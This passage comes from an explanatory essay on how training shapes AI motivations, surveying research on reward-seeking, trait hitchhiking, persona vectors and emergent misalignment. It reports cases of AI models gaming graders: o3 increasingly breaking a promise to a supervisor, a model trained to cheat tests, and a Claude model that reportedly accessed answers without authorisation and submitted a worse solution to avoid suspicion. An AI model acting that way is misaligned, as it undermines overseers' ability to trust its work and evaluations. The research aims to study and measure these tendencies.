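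The model also doesn't specify how an AI encodes its motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris write that they are "not making claims about there being any 'motivation'-shaped or 'belief'-shaped mechanisms" in it. They describe motivations as a way to model inputs and outputs, and point out that any behaviour fits this description if each action counts as the thing sought in its context. Similarly, any agent's behaviour can be explained as reward-seeking if the logarithm of its policy is treated as the reward. Even a correct prediction of what an AI will do in new situations would therefore not describe the mechanisms inside it.

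In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen explained why it matters which motivations an AI has, even when they would all produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that cheats on tests because it seeks reward may look for new ways to get reward when its situation changes, whereas one that cheats out of a bundle of habits tuned to its training probably won't do this competently. Mallen also regretted saying too little about reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Motivations could also change through a kind of cultural evolution, as copies of an AI exchange messages and store memories. Neither process appears in the training objective, and both could continue after training ends.

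### Rival expectations

Alexander Turner, whose maze forecasts appeared earlier, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against treating reward as the natural goal of a trained agent. In Turner's terms, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent. When an action earns reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish may therefore learn to reach for rubbish whenever it sees some nearby, without any thought of reward. Such an agent would have no motive to seize control of the reward signal. On this view, a forecaster should ask which computations were active when reward arrived, and in which contexts, rather than which goal would earn the most reward.

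*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out a broader range of hypotheses about what goals an AI might end up with. Its example is Agent-3, an imagined future AI that can do the work of a research engineer. Agent-3 might pursue the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward, or a proxy that correlated with reward in training. Or it might pursue some other goal, such as one absorbed from science fiction or reached through moral reasoning.

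The main argument that training produces an AI that pursues reward is that an AI pursuing anything else will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will then push it towards reward. Kokotajlo replies that these cases may be too rare to matter, and that most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour, though drug addicts are a partial exception. The maze agent's tendency to head for the top right is an example of an AI pursuing a proxy. Kokotajlo also imagines an AI trained on many computer games that is later distracted from office work by any visible score counter.

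Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland all estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Each person's estimates can add up to more than 100 percent because several hypotheses may be true at once.

| What Agent-3 pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Its developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
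| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different contexts | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted compromise between goals | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Three people who had worked through the same arguments gave forecasts about reward that differed by a factor of ten, so the forecasts depend heavily on individual judgment. They agreed most about goals that change with context. As with the maze questionnaire, these forecasts would be hard to score without a rule for what counts as "prominently".

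Kokotajlo also distinguishes the goals a system represents internally from those that best describe its behaviour. Staff at a company with a humanitarian mission may consult the mission statement in every major decision, rule out options that plainly conflict with it, and choose the most profitable of the rest. Someone who inspected only their documents would conclude that the company pursued its mission. A language model could likewise represent its written specification clearly, and even use it, while something else determined most of its decisions.

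### Testing whether models side with the grader

An AI that wants to help its users and one that wants a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe about their graders, and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

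The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Each party's preference took up about 4,600 documents. They described only what people or graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't simply imitate them. If R is the share of programs that contain comprehensions, the gap in the grader's favour is

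R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The documents had to give two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that everyone else shared it. A shift towards the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please users.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking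 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team adds that a second cheating model, whose tendency to cheat was weaker, showed a much smaller change.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and an invented European law against one another, which makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

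Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

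The late version broke its promise about as often after reading documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. It broke its promise less often after reading documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty. This improvement depended on a belief about grading, and might disappear if the model stopped believing it.

Højmark and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the situations they tested. Their method also can't separate reward-seekers from schemers, because it doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The trend may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.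 Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what made o3's training different.

Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith deserve some credit for predicting the rise in o3, because they had argued years earlier that training could produce models of this kind. Developers have found more specific behaviour by examining the models themselves. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

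### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical account of such changes in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It implies that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

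A simple calculation shows how training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over local habits. Suppose that each time a strategy earns reward, training multiplies its weight by 1.01. A model trains for 1,000 steps in one environment, where it can use either a local habit or reward-seeking, and the habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If both work equally well, training multiplies both weights by about 21,000, and the habit keeps its lead. If the same 1,000 steps are instead divided among ten environments, each with its own habit that starts with the same lead, each habit gets only 100 steps, which multiply its weight by 2.7. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so its weight still grows by a factor of 21,000, and it ends up with about eight times the weight of each habit.

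The calculation assumes that what the model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over fully to the others, and that it tries the strategy often enough for training to strengthen it. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could similarly make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. The variety required, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, was close to a straight line, so each tenfold cut in that probability multiplied the required variety by roughly the same factor.

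But varied training favours every general strategy, including ones unrelated to pleasing a grader, such as arithmetic. Following the user's instructions is just as general as reward-seeking, and a pretrained model may be much more likely to start with it. In the mazes, more varied cheese positions brought the agent closer to the goal its designers intended, because the reward always agreed with that goal. Reward-seeking would have to earn more reward than instruction-following to overtake it, which happens when graders make mistakes or reward something other than what the instructions ask for. A forecaster would therefore need to know how often that happens as well as how varied the training is.

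### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Training can also amplify traits that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how this happens. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average amount of the trait then changes by

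ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait gain probability. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. Overall, 40 percent of the answers agree. If a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8, the share that agrees becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. Agreement rises by four percentage points although the training step rewarded only correctness. The covariance between the multiplier and agreement is also 0.04, and the other term is zero because no individual answer has changed.

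Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints. They varied the share of correct hints from 10 to 90 percent and rewarded only correct answers. They measured sycophancy by how much a wrong hint drew the model towards the suggested answer. The formula's estimates closely followed the changes they measured.

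The team calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each training step, so they could estimate a step's effect only after taking it. A real forecast would have to derive ω from the reward. The earlier formula for the best possible policy offers a way to do this, because it makes ω proportional to exp(r/β) for each prompt. If training reached that optimum, researchers could sample responses from the original model, score them for reward and for the trait, and calculate how common the trait would become. The estimate would fail if high-reward responses were too rare to appear in the sample.

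The term E[ωΔs] matters for encoding because it covers changes in the trait score of an unchanged response. These can happen when researchers measure the trait inside the network, for example as activity along a certain direction. Training may rotate the direction that the model uses for the trait, and the score will then fall even if the trait is as strong as ever. Ordinary training can change the measured layer's activity for a given response, but Soubki and colleagues prevented this by training only the layers after it.

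### From a motivation to its encoding

All these theories describe which motivations or traits training strengthens, but none derives how a network encodes them. In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a possible way to connect the two. A researcher could define a cognitive pattern by the change to the network that removes it, such as erasing one direction of activity. The pattern's influence would then be how much its removal changes the probabilities of the model's actions. If KL divergence is the measure, a pattern whose removal lowers an action's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 has an influence of 0.51, while one whose removal lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5 has an influence of 0.02. They offer this as an illustration and warn that such a change to the network may not correspond to anything meaningful. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues more broadly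 that researchers need concepts that match how training works, and proposes using cognitive patterns.

The most successful forecasts that involve encoding start from a direction that researchers have already found. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues took this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. To find each direction, they instructed a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and recorded its activity during both sets of answers. The difference between the average activity in the two sets is the trait's persona vector. Adding the vector to the model's activity made the trait stronger, so the direction affected behaviour as well as correlating with it.

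They then used the vectors to forecast what further training would do. For each training example, they compared the activity for the answer in the dataset with the activity for the model's own answer to the same question. If v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and h is the activity averaged over an answer, the forecast is the average over all examples of

[h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v.

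Suppose the dataset's answers average 3.5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.0. The difference of 2.5 suggests that training on this dataset will make the model more sycophantic. A dataset that averages 1.1 should have little effect. Subtracting the model's own average corrects for questions that produce high values whatever the answer.

This measure predicted how strongly models would show a trait after training, even for datasets not designed to produce the trait, such as mathematics problems with wrong solutions. The models' activity also moved along the vectors during training, and the size of this movement correlated with the strength of the trait (coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97).

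These are real forecasts, because the researchers could calculate the measure before training on the data. But they depend on earlier inspection of the model. Chen and colleagues found the direction for sycophancy by running the finished model, not by deriving it from the pretraining objective, and a different model would have needed its own vector. They also had to choose the trait, so they could not have noticed a motivation that nobody had thought to name. The method forecasts how far training will move a model along a known direction, and it works only if the model keeps using roughly the same direction for the trait.

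Research on emergent misalignment suggests why models often keep it. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) reports that models trained on different harmful datasets developed a shared direction in their activations for such answers. Removing a direction found in one of these models from the activations of others eliminated much of their misaligned behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a similar result using a sparse autoencoder. The feature that most strongly controlled the behaviour was one the researchers called a "toxic persona".

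Soubki and colleagues suggest hitchhiking as one possible mechanism for emergent misalignment. A 2026 follow-up by Soligo's group, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, comes closer to a normative explanation. To train a model to give harmful answers in only one subject, the researchers had to penalise changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, models learned to be harmful in general. The direction for general misalignment had a lower training error than the narrow one and withstood random disturbances better.

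This resembles the four-point network at the start, which used whichever solution had the lower total loss. There, a theorist could calculate both totals from the task and the penalty. Here, the researchers had to train both solutions to compare them, and the general one was probably easy to learn because pretraining had given the model a concept of a malicious character. Experts surveyed by Betley's team before the original result became known failed to predict it. To derive the direction from the objective, a theorist would have to explain why predicting text produces such a concept, where the network stores it, and why further training strengthens it more easily than a narrow rule.

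The closest thing to an encoded motive in a language model may be a representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used linear probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the model's activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the activity against the grader representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is evidence that the model used the representation, and the growth during training fits the theory that training strengthens reward-seeking.

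But a model can represent what its grader rewards without being motivated to satisfy it, just as the maze network could represent the cheese's location without going there. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about oversight and then ignore or oppose the grader's preferences. A sharper test would add an intervention to their method, replacing the activity for "the grader rewards finishing the task" with the activity for "the grader rewards honesty" and checking whether the model keeps its promise. Researchers would then have to find what makes the model follow the grader's preference instead of the user's.
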